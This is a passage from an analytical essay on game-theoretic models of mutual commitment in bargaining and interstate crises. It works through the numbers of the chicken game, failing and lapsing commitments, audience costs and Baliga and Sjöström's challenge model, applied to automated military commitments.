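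Extra rounds of commitment change nothing in the games that Bade and colleagues study, but Ishii shows that they can matter when players have a limited list of options. In one of Ishii's examples, the players get 1 each without commitments. With four rounds of commitment they can get 9 and 10, an outcome that a single round of pure commitments cannot support. Committing at random in a single round gives them 5 and 3 on average, so random commitment is harmful in chicken but not in every game.

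### Why both sides might bind anyway

The claim that mutual commitment makes collision likely depends on five premises:

1. Each side would rather yield than crash, but would rather win than settle.
2. Each side can bind itself in a way that it cannot undo.
3. Each side decides whether to bind before learning what the other has decided.
4. The positions they bind themselves to are incompatible, so they cannot both be honoured without a fight.
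5. Each side thinks the other is unlikely to bind.

If all five premises are true, both sides bind and they crash. One premise is that each side believes the other is unlikely to bind, which means a probability below 10.9% when C is 10 and ordinary chicken follows. Without that premise, the other four give only a small chance of a collision, such as the 2.0% in the mixed equilibrium. If both sides hold that belief and act on it, both are wrong, so the claim requires two governments to underestimate each other at once.

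An experiment on competing firms suggests that people do make this mistake. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, analysed data that Huck, Müller and Normann had published in 2002. Pairs of students acted as firms selling the same product, whose price fell as they produced more. Each firm could choose its output immediately or wait to see whether the other had already chosen. If both produced 8 units, each earned 64. If one committed to 12 units and the other waited and made its best reply, 6 units, the first earned 72 and the second 36. If both committed to 12, neither earned anything. These four payoffs rank in the same order as in chicken.

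The students played 30 rounds with random partners. Both firms committed to an aggressive output of 10 to 12 units in 6.3% of cases. In 7.4%, one firm did so and the other gave way, so the tactic led to a clash almost as often as it worked. A firm that was still free to yield did not always do so. In another 11.9% of cases, the second firm saw the aggressive commitment and produced more than its best reply, which reduced both firms' profits.

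Carvalho and Santos-Pinto explain the results by supposing that people think different numbers of steps ahead. Some choose at random. Others assume that everyone else chooses at random, so they wait. A third group expects to meet a mixture of these two types and commits early to exploit the ones who wait. When two people from this group meet, both commit, because each has assumed that the other thinks less far ahead. With random error added, this model fits the data better than one based on equilibrium play with errors.

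The 6.3% rate is a poor forecast for military crises. Most of the students who committed aggressively chose less than 12 units, and if both firms produced 10, each still earned 40. A firm choosing between 12 units and waiting should commit if it thinks its rival is less than about 18% likely to do the same. That threshold in chicken is about 11% if C is 10 and 1% if C is 100, so governments have more reason to hesitate. But the students also had practice. Both firms committed aggressively in 10.7% of cases in the first five rounds, well above the average for all 30. Governments face few serious crises with each other, and they can't expect to learn from a collision in the first one.

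Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment gave little support to the premise that the two positions are incompatible. One person proposed a division of 12 euros and another accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the other person got nothing. In one version, both could first commit to a minimum share for themselves without knowing the other's choice. The proposer already had the advantage and stood to gain nothing by committing, much like the side that everyone expects to win in chicken.

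The proposers committed anyway, but both sides mostly committed to about half the money, so their demands were compatible. By the later rounds they lost almost nothing to failed deals, whereas people playing without commitments still often failed to agree. An even split is an obvious position for both sides to commit to. Chicken has no such position, because each side can only hold or yield. A dispute over a strait may have one, if each navy can commit itself to staying on its own side of the middle.

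The evidence is more mixed on whether people take the other side's commitments into account. Chlaß and Miettinen found that people changed their commitments when the other person gained the power to commit. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which recipients of offers committed in much the same way whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to. If governments behave like those recipients, each may bind itself without much thought about whether its rival already has.

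A government may also automate its forces for reasons unrelated to winning a game of chicken. For example, it may think its officers would react too slowly to a missile, which is why the US Navy lets the Phalanx gun fire automatically. A worse collision (a higher C) then doesn't make the government less likely to bind itself, although it would in the mixed equilibrium. If each of two governments has a 30% chance of giving up control for such reasons, independently of the other, both will do so 9% of the time, whether C is 10 or 10,000.

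## Commitments that may fail or be withdrawn

The last section assumed that a side which tries to bind itself always succeeds and can never go back. In practice, the picket boats may break down before the frigate reaches the line, or the navy may have quietly kept a working receiver on board. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) describes commitments that collapse when an event gives the negotiator an excuse. In the paper's example, a government bases its position in climate talks on its emissions per head, and then scientists find that those emissions are much higher than it had thought.

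Economists model weak commitments in two ways. Some give each attempt a reliability, q, the probability that it succeeds and cannot be undone. Others let a side withdraw its commitment by bearing a revocation cost. Weaker commitments can prevent collisions, because a side heading for a fight can more often get out of it. But they also give a side less reason to yield to a rival whose commitment may fail, and so more reason to try to bind itself. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how much worse a collision is than yielding.

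### Learning the price of retreat too late

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford 1982) formalizes Schelling's verbal argument about commitment. Two sides have to divide a prize, and each announces a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands add up to more than the prize, each side learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose. Each then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer, and if both stick, neither gets anything.

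A government with a picket of boats could be in this position. It may plan to recall the boats if the frigate keeps coming, but learn whether the other navy is jamming the link only when it sends the recall signal. The government can back down with little loss if the link works, but it can't back down at all if the link is jammed.

Political costs can be just as hard to predict. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, gives the example of Anna Hazare, an activist who clashed with the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. When the two sides announced their demands, nobody could be sure how the public would react. Public opinion swung heavily behind Hazare, who could not have retreated without losing credibility with a huge number of supporters. The government had less to lose and backed down.

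Dutta also simplifies Crawford's model so that backing down costs a side either nothing or more than the whole prize. Each side independently faces the high cost with probability q. If the prize is worth 100 and q is 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which each side demands 75. A quarter of the time neither can back down, and both get nothing. Half the time only one can, so it accepts 25 and the other gets 75. In the remaining quarter both back down and get 50 each. Each side averages 37.5, although they could have had 50 each if both had demanded half.

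In this equilibrium, for any q, each side demands 50(1 + q), and they fail to agree with probability q². At q = 0.9, each demands 95, both get nothing 81% of the time, and each averages 9.5. Neither wants to give in at the start, because accepting the other's terms would leave it with only 5.

Dutta proves that if q is below 0.5, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement, so the sides can't be expected to avoid the risk by each asking for half. Crawford had found something similar for commitments that are unlikely to hold. Suppose q is 0.3 and everyone expects both sides to ask for 50. A side that asks for 73 instead will be unable to retreat while the other can 21% of the time, and both will be stuck only 9% of the time. Its average result rises from 50 to 56, and the other side has the same incentive to ask for more.

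Dutta finds that disagreement remains possible without secrecy about the costs. It can occur when both sides can see both costs before deciding whether to back down, and even when they know from the start that they will face the same cost.

### Why both sides try to bind themselves

In Crawford's model, a side that can retreat at an acceptable loss still has to decide whether to do so. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) leaves that decision out. Before the talks, each side either waits or tries, at a small cost c, to bind itself to a minimum share of a prize worth 1. Neither sees the other's choice. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and otherwise the side stays free.

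If both sides end up free, they divide the prize in some agreed way, here equally. If only one attempt works, the side that made it gets the share it claimed and the other gets the rest. If both attempts work and the claims add up to more than 1, neither side gets anything.

Ellingsen and Miettinen solve the model by striking out bad strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the rival does. A sensible side will never use it, and once the rival knows this, more strategies may become dominated in turn. Economists call this procedure iterated strict dominance. Here it takes three steps:

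1. Neither side tries to bind itself to half the prize or less. By waiting it would get at least as much, whatever the other side did, and it would save c.
2. Neither side tries to bind itself to more than half but less than everything. After the first step, any two successful commitments clash, and then the size of the claim makes no difference. If only one attempt works, a larger claim brings more. With q below 1 there is always some chance that the other side will be free, so claiming the whole prize does better than claiming 80% of it.
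3. Neither side waits. If the rival waits, trying for everything raises a side's average share from 1/2 to (1 + q)/2. If the rival also tries for everything, waiting brings (1 − q)/2 on average and trying brings (1 − q²)/2. The gain from trying is then q(1 − q)/2, so trying is better in both cases as long as c is smaller than that.

In the only remaining outcome, both sides try to commit to demanding the whole prize. With probability q², both attempts succeed and the sides end in conflict.

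| Reliability (q) | Chance of conflict (q²) | Each side's average share, before paying c | Attempting is dominant if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.010 | 0.005 |

The result changes if commitment attempts never fail. Ellingsen and Miettinen show that three outcomes then survive. In two of them, one side takes everything and the other waits, so there is no conflict. In the third, conflict is very likely. For example, if c is 0.01 and uncommitted sides split the prize equally, each side binds itself 98% of the time, and they clash in 96% of cases.

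A small chance of failure removes the two peaceful outcomes. A side that is certain its rival will take everything gains nothing by trying to commit itself. But if the rival's commitment might fail, the side wants its own commitment to be in place when that happens. Giving in to a rival that claims everything is worth nothing, so even a 1% chance of failure makes trying worthwhile if the side loses very little by it.

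Unlike the argument in the last section, Ellingsen and Miettinen's does not require both sides to underestimate each other. Each side can predict exactly what the other will do and still have no reason to wait. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, offers such models as an alternative to the usual explanation of failed bargaining and war, which is that the sides hide information from each other.

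### When a crash is much worse than yielding

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, fighting is no worse for a side than giving in. On the scale used for chicken, where settling is 0, winning is +1 and yielding is −1, conflict also has a payoff of −1, so C is 1. War between two well-armed states is normally far worse than giving in. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, puts q into the game of chicken with a larger C. It assumes that two free sides settle, and it ignores the small loss from attempting a commitment.

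If B waits, A gets 0 by waiting and q on average by trying to bind itself. If B tries, A averages −q by waiting, because it has to yield whenever B succeeds. If both try, A is as likely to win alone as to lose alone, so those outcomes cancel out. That leaves only the crash, which has payoff −C and probability q², so A averages −Cq². When B tries, trying is therefore better for A than waiting only if q is below 1/C.

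With C at 10, both sides therefore try regardless of what the other does only if their commitments work less than 10% of the time, and they then collide at most 1% of the time. Above that threshold, trying is no longer always best, and there are two equilibria in which one side tries, the other waits and they never collide. In a third equilibrium, each side tries with probability 1/(Cq). Each then binds itself with probability q × 1/(Cq), or 1/C, so they collide with probability 1/C². The table shows the equilibrium in which both sides behave alike.

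| Crash cost (C) | Reliability (q) | Threshold (1/C) | How often each side tries | Chance of collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | always | 0.25% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 14% | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 71% | 25% |
| 1.25 | 0.7 | 0.8 | always | 49% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | always | 81% |

The last row is Ellingsen and Miettinen's own case. Their result does not hold for a war that both sides regard as ten times worse than yielding. In such a war, raising the reliability of the boats from 70% to 100% leaves the chance of a collision at 1%, because each side compensates by trying to commit less often. If two free sides played ordinary chicken instead of settling, the threshold would be 10.9% and the chance of a collision about 2.0%, the same figures as for commitments that never fail.

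C is the loss from a collision divided by the loss from yielding, so it can fall because yielding becomes worse, even if war would be just as bad as before. Suppose each side would lose 10 units in a war. If the side that yields only has to reroute its ships, a loss of 1 unit, C is 10. If it has to disarm and replace its government, a loss of 8 units, C is 1.25. With q at 0.7, lowering C from 10 to 1.25 raises the chance of a collision from 1% to 49%. In this model, the danger therefore comes from harsh demands, which make yielding nearly as bad as fighting.

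That example assumes that winning is worth as much to one side as the other side loses by yielding. More generally, let W be the value of winning, L the loss from yielding and K the loss from a crash. A tries to bind itself, whatever B does, if B's reliability is below W/(W + K − L). With W and L at 1 and K at 10, this threshold is 10%. If B raises its demand so that A would lose 8 by yielding, while winning is still worth only 1 to A, the threshold rises to 33%. B's harsher demand makes A more willing to bind itself, although A's aims have not changed.

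A's own reliability doesn't appear in this threshold, because A holds back only to avoid the risk that B has succeeded. Governments that doubt each other's systems may therefore both commit and collide. Suppose C is 10 and each government thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other's automated response is real and will work. Each then tries to bind itself. If both systems actually work 90% of the time, the two collide in 81% of cases, as often as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, but the collision is ten times as bad. Such doubts are plausible, since Schwartz and Horowitz expect claims about automated launch systems to be extremely hard to check.

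A side that moves first can make a counter-commitment less attractive by asking for less. According to Dutta, Li has shown that the conflict in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model may depend on whether the sides act at the same time or in turn. Suppose the prize is worth 1, q is 0.7, and B sees A's attempt, but not whether it will succeed, before choosing. If A tries to commit to taking everything, B does best to attempt a commitment too, and each averages about 0.26. If A claims 0.78 and leaves 0.22 for B, B does better to wait than to risk that share, so they never clash and A averages about 0.70. A more reliable commitment lets A leave less. At q = 0.9, B will wait for 6% of the prize.

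### Commitments that lapse

In the models so far, a successful commitment lasts until it is too late to agree. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough Negotiations*, study commitments that each have some chance of ending in every period. Talks can go on indefinitely, and a side whose commitment has ended can make a new one. Both sides still begin by committing to incompatible offers, but they agree as soon as one commitment ends, so they lose time but not the whole prize. The side whose commitments last longer can expect a larger share, and the terms become more equal if commitments end sooner.

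The chance that a commitment will end helps in a strike or a blockade, where each extra week does limited damage. At a picket, the damage happens all at once, when the frigate reaches the line. If two opposing commitments each have an independent 10% chance of ending in any week, both will still be in force after four weeks 43% of the time, and after twelve weeks 8% of the time. At least one side will therefore probably be free again by the time a fleet three months away arrives, but a fleet already at sea may arrive while both are still bound.

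Commitments that end on a known schedule can remove the delay. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models two sides that take turns making offers. Before each offer, both can commit to a minimum share at a small cost, and the commitments end with the round. The model has only one possible outcome, in which the sides agree at once.

The side that receives the first offer has the advantage. The side making the offer can see the other's commitment before making it, so it would gain nothing by paying for a commitment itself. The recipient knows this and commits to the largest share that the other side would rather grant than wait another round. Only one side has a reason to commit, so commitments do not collide. Miettinen and Perea expect losses to return if commitments carry over into later rounds.

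In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, several parties try to bind themselves at the start of every round, and each attempt may fail. If everyone has to agree, an equilibrium with delay always exists, and one without delay exists only if commitments are reliable enough and the parties few enough. If the rules allow even one party to be left out, delay disappears, because a party that demands too much can expect the others to reach a deal without it. Two governments in a crisis cannot avoid delay this way, since neither can outvote the other.

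### Prices that both sides know in advance

In Crawford's model, the sides gamble because they don't know what penalty they would face for retreating. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) assumes that they do know, and that the penalty grows as a side concedes more. Under certain conditions, there is then a single equilibrium, in which the sides reach a deal. A side gets a larger share when each further concession would add more to its penalty. As Schelling had argued, a leader who would suffer more from backing down gets better terms, but here the sides don't have to fight to establish who would suffer more.

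Harsh demands also weaken the side that makes them. In Dutta's version, each side loses a fixed amount for every unit by which its share falls short of its demand. Suppose the prize is 100 and the fixed amount is 1 for both sides. A demands 80, expecting B to ask for only 20, but B asks for 50, so the demands exceed the prize by 30. B will not back down, because A's demand would leave it only 20 and it would lose 30 for falling short, a net loss of 10. If A backs down, it gets 50 and loses 30, which leaves 20. This is better than nothing, so A gives in.

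Each side therefore has to leave some of the prize to the other. In this example, the equilibrium shares lie between 33% and 67%. If both sides face a penalty of 4 instead of 1, the range narrows to between 44% and 56%. If only A faces the higher penalty, A gets between 67% and 83%.

Dutta applies the same idea to the uncertain costs of Crawford's model. Suppose the cost of retreat can take any value from zero to more than the whole prize, both sides face the same cost, and each learns it almost exactly before deciding whether to retreat. If the sides do not choose their demands at random, no equilibrium then involves disagreement. When the demands clash and the cost of retreat is low enough, the side that asked for clearly more gives in, so each side wants to have made the smaller demand. Disagreement also disappears when the two costs are independent but tend to be high. The results that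 assume costs are either zero or prohibitive are therefore fragile.

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023, journal version 2024) extends the model to talks that can continue for any number of rounds. If neither side concedes, both make new demands in the next round. In some equilibria, agreement is delayed, and demands start out extreme and soften over time. But Dutta finds that "familiar" bargainers, who would never stick to a plan if another available plan would suit both better, agree at once. As the penalty for conceding becomes extremely large, only one division of the prize remains possible for them.

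Two hostile governments would find it hard to reach familiarity in this sense, because they would have to recognise a better plan together and trust each other to switch to it. Governments that have faced each other in several similar crises might come close, but governments in a first crisis involving a new kind of weapon probably would not.

The models also differ in what makes a commitment hold. A leader who has promised on television not to give up the strait will usually suffer more from giving up all of it than from giving up a little, so a rival has a reason to moderate its demands. An uncrewed boat without a receiver is equally hard to recall whether it guards the whole strait or only the near half. Its reliability depends on its engineering and not on how much either side demands, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. Automation may therefore remove one of the reasons to keep demands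 moderate.

It could keep the link if the automated response varied with the size of the challenge, for example by firing only on ships that came within a mile of the coast and following the rest. Even then, a rival could no longer gain anything by making it easier for the other government to change its mind, because the government would have no decision left to make. In its simplest form, the uncrewed picket resembles a model in which conflict is unavoidable when C is close to 1, and very unlikely when C is large and both sides understand that.

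### Dividing 12 euros

Few laboratory experiments test commitments of this kind. In one, by Chlaß and Miettinen, a proposer and a recipient divided 12 euros. The experiment compared three versions of the game: one in which neither player could commit, one in which only the recipient could commit beforehand to a minimum share, and one in which both could do so at the same time. Each of the 288 students in Jena, Germany, played only one version, for 16 rounds with a different partner each time. The median student took home 11 euros.

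A selfish recipient who could commit should have demanded 10 euros, leaving the 2 euros that the proposer would have received if the talks had failed. No recipient did this, and those who could commit demanded about 6.4 euros on average, close to the even split that most players chose when both sides could commit.

By the last round, pairs were about 21 percentage points more likely to agree than in the plain version when only the recipient could commit, and about 26 points more likely when both could. By then, recipients earned about 3.6 euros in the plain version and about 6 in the other two. Proposers' last-round earnings in those two versions did not differ significantly from those in the plain version, so the recipients' gains came mainly from deals that would otherwise have failed. Proposers earned about 0.4 euros more when both sides could commit than when only the recipient could.

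Chlaß and Miettinen think fairness between the players explains these results better than calculation. Suppose a recipient commits to 7 euros. The proposer can take the remaining 5, or refuse and get 2. Refusing costs the proposer 3 euros but deprives a greedy partner of 7. The proposer will refuse if each euro that such a partner gets bothers them as much as losing two-thirds of a euro. A recipient who expects this does better to commit to only 6. Chlaß and Miettinen also suggest that people care about how many choices each side has left, and that committing to half leaves both sides with equally few.

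The experiment only partly tests Ellingsen and Miettinen's argument. In their theory, everyone tries for the whole prize because a rival's attempt to commit might fail. Commitments in the experiment cost nothing and always worked, so the students faced no such chance. The experiment does count against the step in which a side that binds itself claims everything. Hardly anyone came close to doing so when half the money was an obvious alternative and a partner could refuse out of spite.

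In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, described by Chlaß and Miettinen, recipients chose both a minimum demand and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. A recipient who demands 6 with a penalty of 4 is only partly committed, since taking an offer of 5 still leaves a gain of 1. Proposers conceded more to recipients whose penalties were large enough that accepting less would gain them nothing, yet many recipients chose weak penalties. People may prefer to keep a way out even when giving it up would get them a better offer, which would make two-sided lock-in less common than the theory implies.

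In the other experiment, by Fershtman and Gneezy in 2001, players who bargained through a delegate whose incentives the other side could see did better than players who bargained in person. Using such a delegate is close to handing a decision to a machine whose program the rival can read. But the two sides could not commit at the same time, so their commitments could not collide.

The stakes in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment were small, which limits how far its results apply to war. Nobody could lose money, and a recipient who got nothing because the talks failed was no worse off than one who had given the proposer everything. The experiment had no equivalent of a crash ten times worse than yielding, the case where the arithmetic for chicken is most reassuring. It therefore can't show whether people become as cautious as that arithmetic assumes when a collision would be a disaster.

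It is also unclear how larger stakes would change behaviour. A refusal made out of spite costs a student 3 euros. If refusing meant a war, a government might accept an unfair demand that the student would have rejected, and its rival might then find that harsh commitments work. The rival might instead be too frightened to make them. Unlike students, governments also have publics who would punish a retreat, which makes yielding less attractive relative to fighting.

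When both students could commit, the chance of agreement rose by about 2 percentage points with each round, as they learned that nearly everyone asked for half. Two navies facing each other across a strait for the first time would have no such experience, and they may not agree on what counts as half. The students' commitments also could not be triggered by mistake, as automated military commitments could be.

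## Formal models of mutual commitment between states

The bargainers in the last section got nothing if they failed to agree. Two governments that fail to agree about a territory can fight for it, and one of them will usually end up holding it. A government should therefore reject any deal worth less to it than what it expects from that war.

### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war for all of it, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.4 to each. A should prefer any deal that gives it more than 0.4 to war, and B should prefer any deal that leaves A with less than 0.6. Political scientists call the deals that give A between 0.4 and 0.6 the bargaining range.

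The width of the range is the sum of the two sides' costs of war, here 0.2. If A grew stronger and had a 70% chance of winning, the range would shift to 0.6 to 0.8 but would be no narrower. A war that cost each side 0.4 would widen the original range to 0.1 to 0.9. As long as war is costly, some deal is better for both sides than fighting.

This makes wars hard to explain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave three main reasons why rational governments might still fight. One side may hide how strong or determined it is, the prize may be impossible to divide, or power may be shifting so that one side can't trust the other to keep a deal later. Mutual commitment adds a fourth reason, because each side may narrow the range in its own favour until nothing is left.

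### Two public promises

Tarar and Leventoǧlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, study leaders who announce publicly what they must get from a negotiation. A leader who then accepts less pays a political penalty at home, known as an audience cost. They show that such a promise brings better terms even when the rival already knows everything about the leader, because the penalty changes what the leader is willing to accept. Many political scientists also treat these promises as a way to reveal how determined a leader is.

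If the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, A's leader might promise to get at least 0.55 and face an invented penalty of 0.25 for accepting less. An offer of 0.54 is then worth 0.29 to the leader, who would rather fight because war is worth 0.4. The range is now 0.55 to 0.6. B still prefers keeping 0.45 to fighting, so A gets 0.55.

B's leader can make the same promise. A's share must then be at least 0.55 to satisfy A's leader and at most 0.45 to satisfy B's, so no deal is possible. The states fight and expect 0.4 each, although an even split would have given each 0.5.

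This is a game of chicken if the two leaders split the territory evenly when neither makes a promise. Compared with an even split, a leader loses 0.05 by giving way alone and 0.1 by going to war, so C is 2. In the mixed equilibrium, each leader makes the promise half the time, and they fight in a quarter of their disputes.

Promising more makes war even easier to reach. If A's leader promises to get 0.6, B is left with 0.4, which is what it expects from fighting. C is now 1, and B loses nothing by making the same promise. If both leaders promise 0.6, neither can do better by changing course alone, because giving way and fighting both yield 0.4. War is then an equilibrium even though both sides have complete information, the territory is divisible and the balance of power is stable.

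A more destructive war doesn't remove this equilibrium. If war costs each side 0.4, a leader can commit to demanding 0.9, leaving the rival 0.1, which is again what the rival would expect from fighting. The demand grows with the cost of war, so C is still 1.

### How large the penalty must be

The table shows what happens in the first example, where the promise is 0.55, if the penalty changes. The assumptions are that a leader who promises alone gets 0.55 and that two leaders who both break their promises meet halfway.

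| Loss from breaking the promise | Result if both leaders promise 0.55 | Each leader's payoff | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | an even split, and both break their promises | 0.46 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.07 | an even split, and both break their promises | 0.43 | chicken |
| 0.25 | war | 0.40 | chicken |

War follows only if the penalty is above 0.1, each side's loss from the war itself. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, doubts that leaders often face penalties this large. He calls it a "heroic" assumption that damage to something as vague as national honour could outweigh the deaths and destruction of a war. The assumption is more plausible if the leader would lose office by retreating and the people killed in the war would be others.

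The top row of the table resembles Leventoğlu and Tarar's earlier model, from 2005. In that model, two negotiators who face fairly similar penalties for backing down both make high public demands, which cannot both be met. Each does better by going public whatever the other does. In the table's terms, a leader who promises gets 0.55 instead of 0.5 if the rival stays silent, and 0.46 instead of 0.45 if the rival has promised too. When both promise, each gets 0.46, less than the 0.5 each would get if both stayed silent.

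That gives leaders a reason to negotiate in secret. No audience sees a secret offer, so a leader can withdraw it without a penalty, and neither side gains leverage over the other. The 2005 and 2009 models both lead to this conclusion. This secrecy hides offers from voters, but it does not hide a state's commitments from its rival.

Secret talks are hard to sustain because, in a prisoner's dilemma, each leader would still gain by being the only one to go public. They also don't remove commitments that don't depend on an audience. An uncrewed picket that cannot receive orders will fire on a frigate whether or not the governments met in public.

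A public promise can also prevent a war. In a later model, *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2013) gives leaders private information and finds that audience costs can make war less likely through bargaining leverage, without revealing anything. An example with invented numbers shows one way this could work. Suppose war is worth 0.4 to B and either 0.3 or 0.45 to A. B doesn't know which, but thinks 0.3 is 60% likely. If B offers 0.45, A always accepts and B keeps 0.55. If B offers 0.3, B has a 60% chance of keeping 0.7 and a 40% chance of war, for an average payoff of 0.58. B therefore makes the lower offer, and they go to war 40% of the time.

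Now suppose A's leader promises to get at least 0.45 and faces a large penalty for taking less. A will refuse 0.3 whichever kind of opponent it is, so B has nothing to gain from gambling on that offer. B offers 0.45 and there is no war, even though B still doesn't know which kind of opponent A is. One side's promise produces this benefit, but if B also promises to get more than 0.55, the bargaining range disappears as before.

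Tarar and Leventoǧlu's 2009 model also suggests that a leader may call a province sacred and indivisible only to extract a large concession. A compromise may still be possible, and an opponent who takes the claim literally could give up on it.

### An order that nobody can withdraw

Baliga and Sjöström (2019, journal version 2020), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, model a firmer commitment than a public promise. Two states each hold part of a disputed territory. Each can challenge the status quo by giving its military an order, which it can't revoke, to cross the line and occupy a larger share. Three rules determine what follows:

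1. If neither side challenges, each keeps what it has.
2. If only one side challenges, the other sees the claim and either concedes or fights. The challenger can't turn back.
3. If both sides challenge, they fight, because their orders are incompatible.

The winner of a war takes the whole territory. If two equally strong sides challenge at the same time, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one challenges and the other resists, the challenger's chance is 50% plus θ, where θ is the first-mover advantage. A θ of 0.2 gives the challenger a 70% chance. A negative θ would give the advantage to the side that waits to be attacked.

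Baliga and Sjöström cite Russia's annexation of Crimea and China's island-building in the South China Sea as recent moves that force the other side to either accept the loss or risk a major war by resisting. They quote the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who agreed during the Berlin crisis that the city was not worth a war to the Soviet Union either, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier." If both sides move into the same area, as China and India did before their 1962 war, neither has the choice between accepting the loss and resisting.

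Challenging also has a cost apart from the war, including troops and equipment, sanctions and lost goodwill abroad. Looking tough at home or distracting voters from other problems reduces this cost for a leader and may even turn it into a benefit. Each side knows its own cost of challenging but not the other's. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Mao Zedong and Jawaharlal Nehru, who probably could not fully understand each other's domestic concerns before 1962.

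### A worked example

In one of Baliga and Sjöström's examples, each side starts with half the territory. Gaining the other half adds 0.25 to a side's payoff, but losing its own half subtracts 0.75, because land it already holds matters more to it. A war subtracts a further 0.5 from each side's payoff, and there is no first-mover advantage. The cost of challenging is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

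A war between equals has a payoff of +0.25 or −0.75 with equal chance, an average of −0.25. Subtracting the cost of war lowers this to −0.75, the same payoff as giving up everything without a fight. A side that faces a challenge is therefore willing to concede the whole territory, and a challenger who knows this claims all of it.

If B challenges, A's expected payoff is −0.75 whether or not A also challenges, and challenging adds A's own cost. If B does not challenge, A gains 0.25 by challenging, minus that cost. A should therefore challenge only if its cost is below 0.25 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that B challenges.

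Both sides can work out p, the probability that each will challenge, in steps. A side whose cost is above 0.25 won't challenge, so p is at most 25%. Given that limit, a side whose cost is below 0.1875 will challenge, so p is at least 18.75%. That in turn means a side whose cost is above 0.203 won't challenge, and further steps converge on p = 20%. The two sides therefore fight in 4% of cases, one side takes the territory without a war in 32%, and nothing happens in 64%.

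### Why wars can stay rare

In this example the orders never fail, and a side loses as much by yielding as by colliding, so C is 1. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, conflict is almost certain when commitments are nearly perfect and C is 1. Here the probability of conflict is 4%, because each side's decision depends on its own cost, and a challenge isn't worthwhile at three quarters of the possible costs, even against a rival who is sure to give in.

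The uncertainty also determines who backs down, which ordinary chicken leaves open. When each side might face any of a wide range of costs, the game has only one equilibrium, which the sides can reach by reasoning like that above. This requires real uncertainty about both sides. If only B's cost is in doubt, and A is known to be a state that would challenge a passive rival but not an aggressive one, there can again be several equilibria.

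The low figure depends heavily on what challenges cost. The following variations keep the rest of the example the same:

| Range of possible costs of challenging | Chance that each side challenges | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 20% | 4% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 33% | 11% |
| −0.5 to 0.5, so that half of leaders gain at home by challenging | 60% | 36% |

The second row could describe two states that start to use uncrewed boats, which risk no crews and may bring milder condemnation. The third could describe two leaders under nationalist pressure. Baliga and Sjöström's result therefore shows that perfect commitments need not make war likely, but it gives no reason to expect war to be unlikely when states lose little by making commitments, as may be the case with automated ones.

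### First-mover advantage and the cost of war

Baliga and Sjöström prove that a larger first-mover advantage makes war more likely. A side facing a challenger with a head start expects to do worse in a war, so it will concede more to avoid one. The larger concession makes challenging more attractive to both sides, so they challenge at the same time more often.

More surprisingly, a costlier war can have the same effect. It makes a collision worse, which discourages challenges, but it also leads a side facing a challenge to give up more land, which encourages them. In a symmetric contest, the encouragement is stronger as long as the cost of war and θ add up to less than 0.5, with the whole territory valued at 1. Beyond that point, the rival is already willing to concede everything, so a costlier war brings the challenger no extra land and only discourages challenges.

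The next table applies their formulas to the example, with the cost of challenging again between 0 and 1. Only the row with a war cost of 0.5 is their own.

| Cost of war to each side | First-mover advantage (θ) | Share a challenger claims | Chance that each side challenges | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 73% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 87% | 19% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 100% | 29% | 8.7% |
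| 0.3 | 0 | 87% | 15% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100% | 14% | 2.0% |

Baliga and Sjöström think this may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars. Khrushchev supported the Cuban revolution in 1960, apparently convinced that the United States would accept it once it had happened rather than risk a major war. The explanation fits, but one could tell a similar story about almost any provocation, and they do not test it against other cases.

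New weapons that reduce the cost of war could therefore raise or lower the risk of war. In the table, cutting the cost from 1 to 0.5 doubles the chance of war, but cutting it from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces that chance by more than half.

A change in the balance of power has a similarly uneven effect on the risk of war. Suppose B is weaker than A and holds less land. As B grows stronger, it becomes more inclined to challenge and A less so. If the division of land matched their strengths at the start, the risk of war rises at first, because the land matters more to B than to A. Once B is strong enough, A would rather give way than resist or challenge, so the risk falls again and B gains land without a fight.

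### When the game is chicken and when it is a stag hunt

The two sides' choices are strategic complements, as in a stag hunt, only if the cost of war is fairly low and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise they are strategic substitutes, as in chicken. In the example above, complementarity requires a cost of war below 0.25 and a θ above 0.125 plus half the cost of war. Two of the six rows in the table meet both conditions, those with a cost of war of 0.1 and θ at 0.2 or 0.4.

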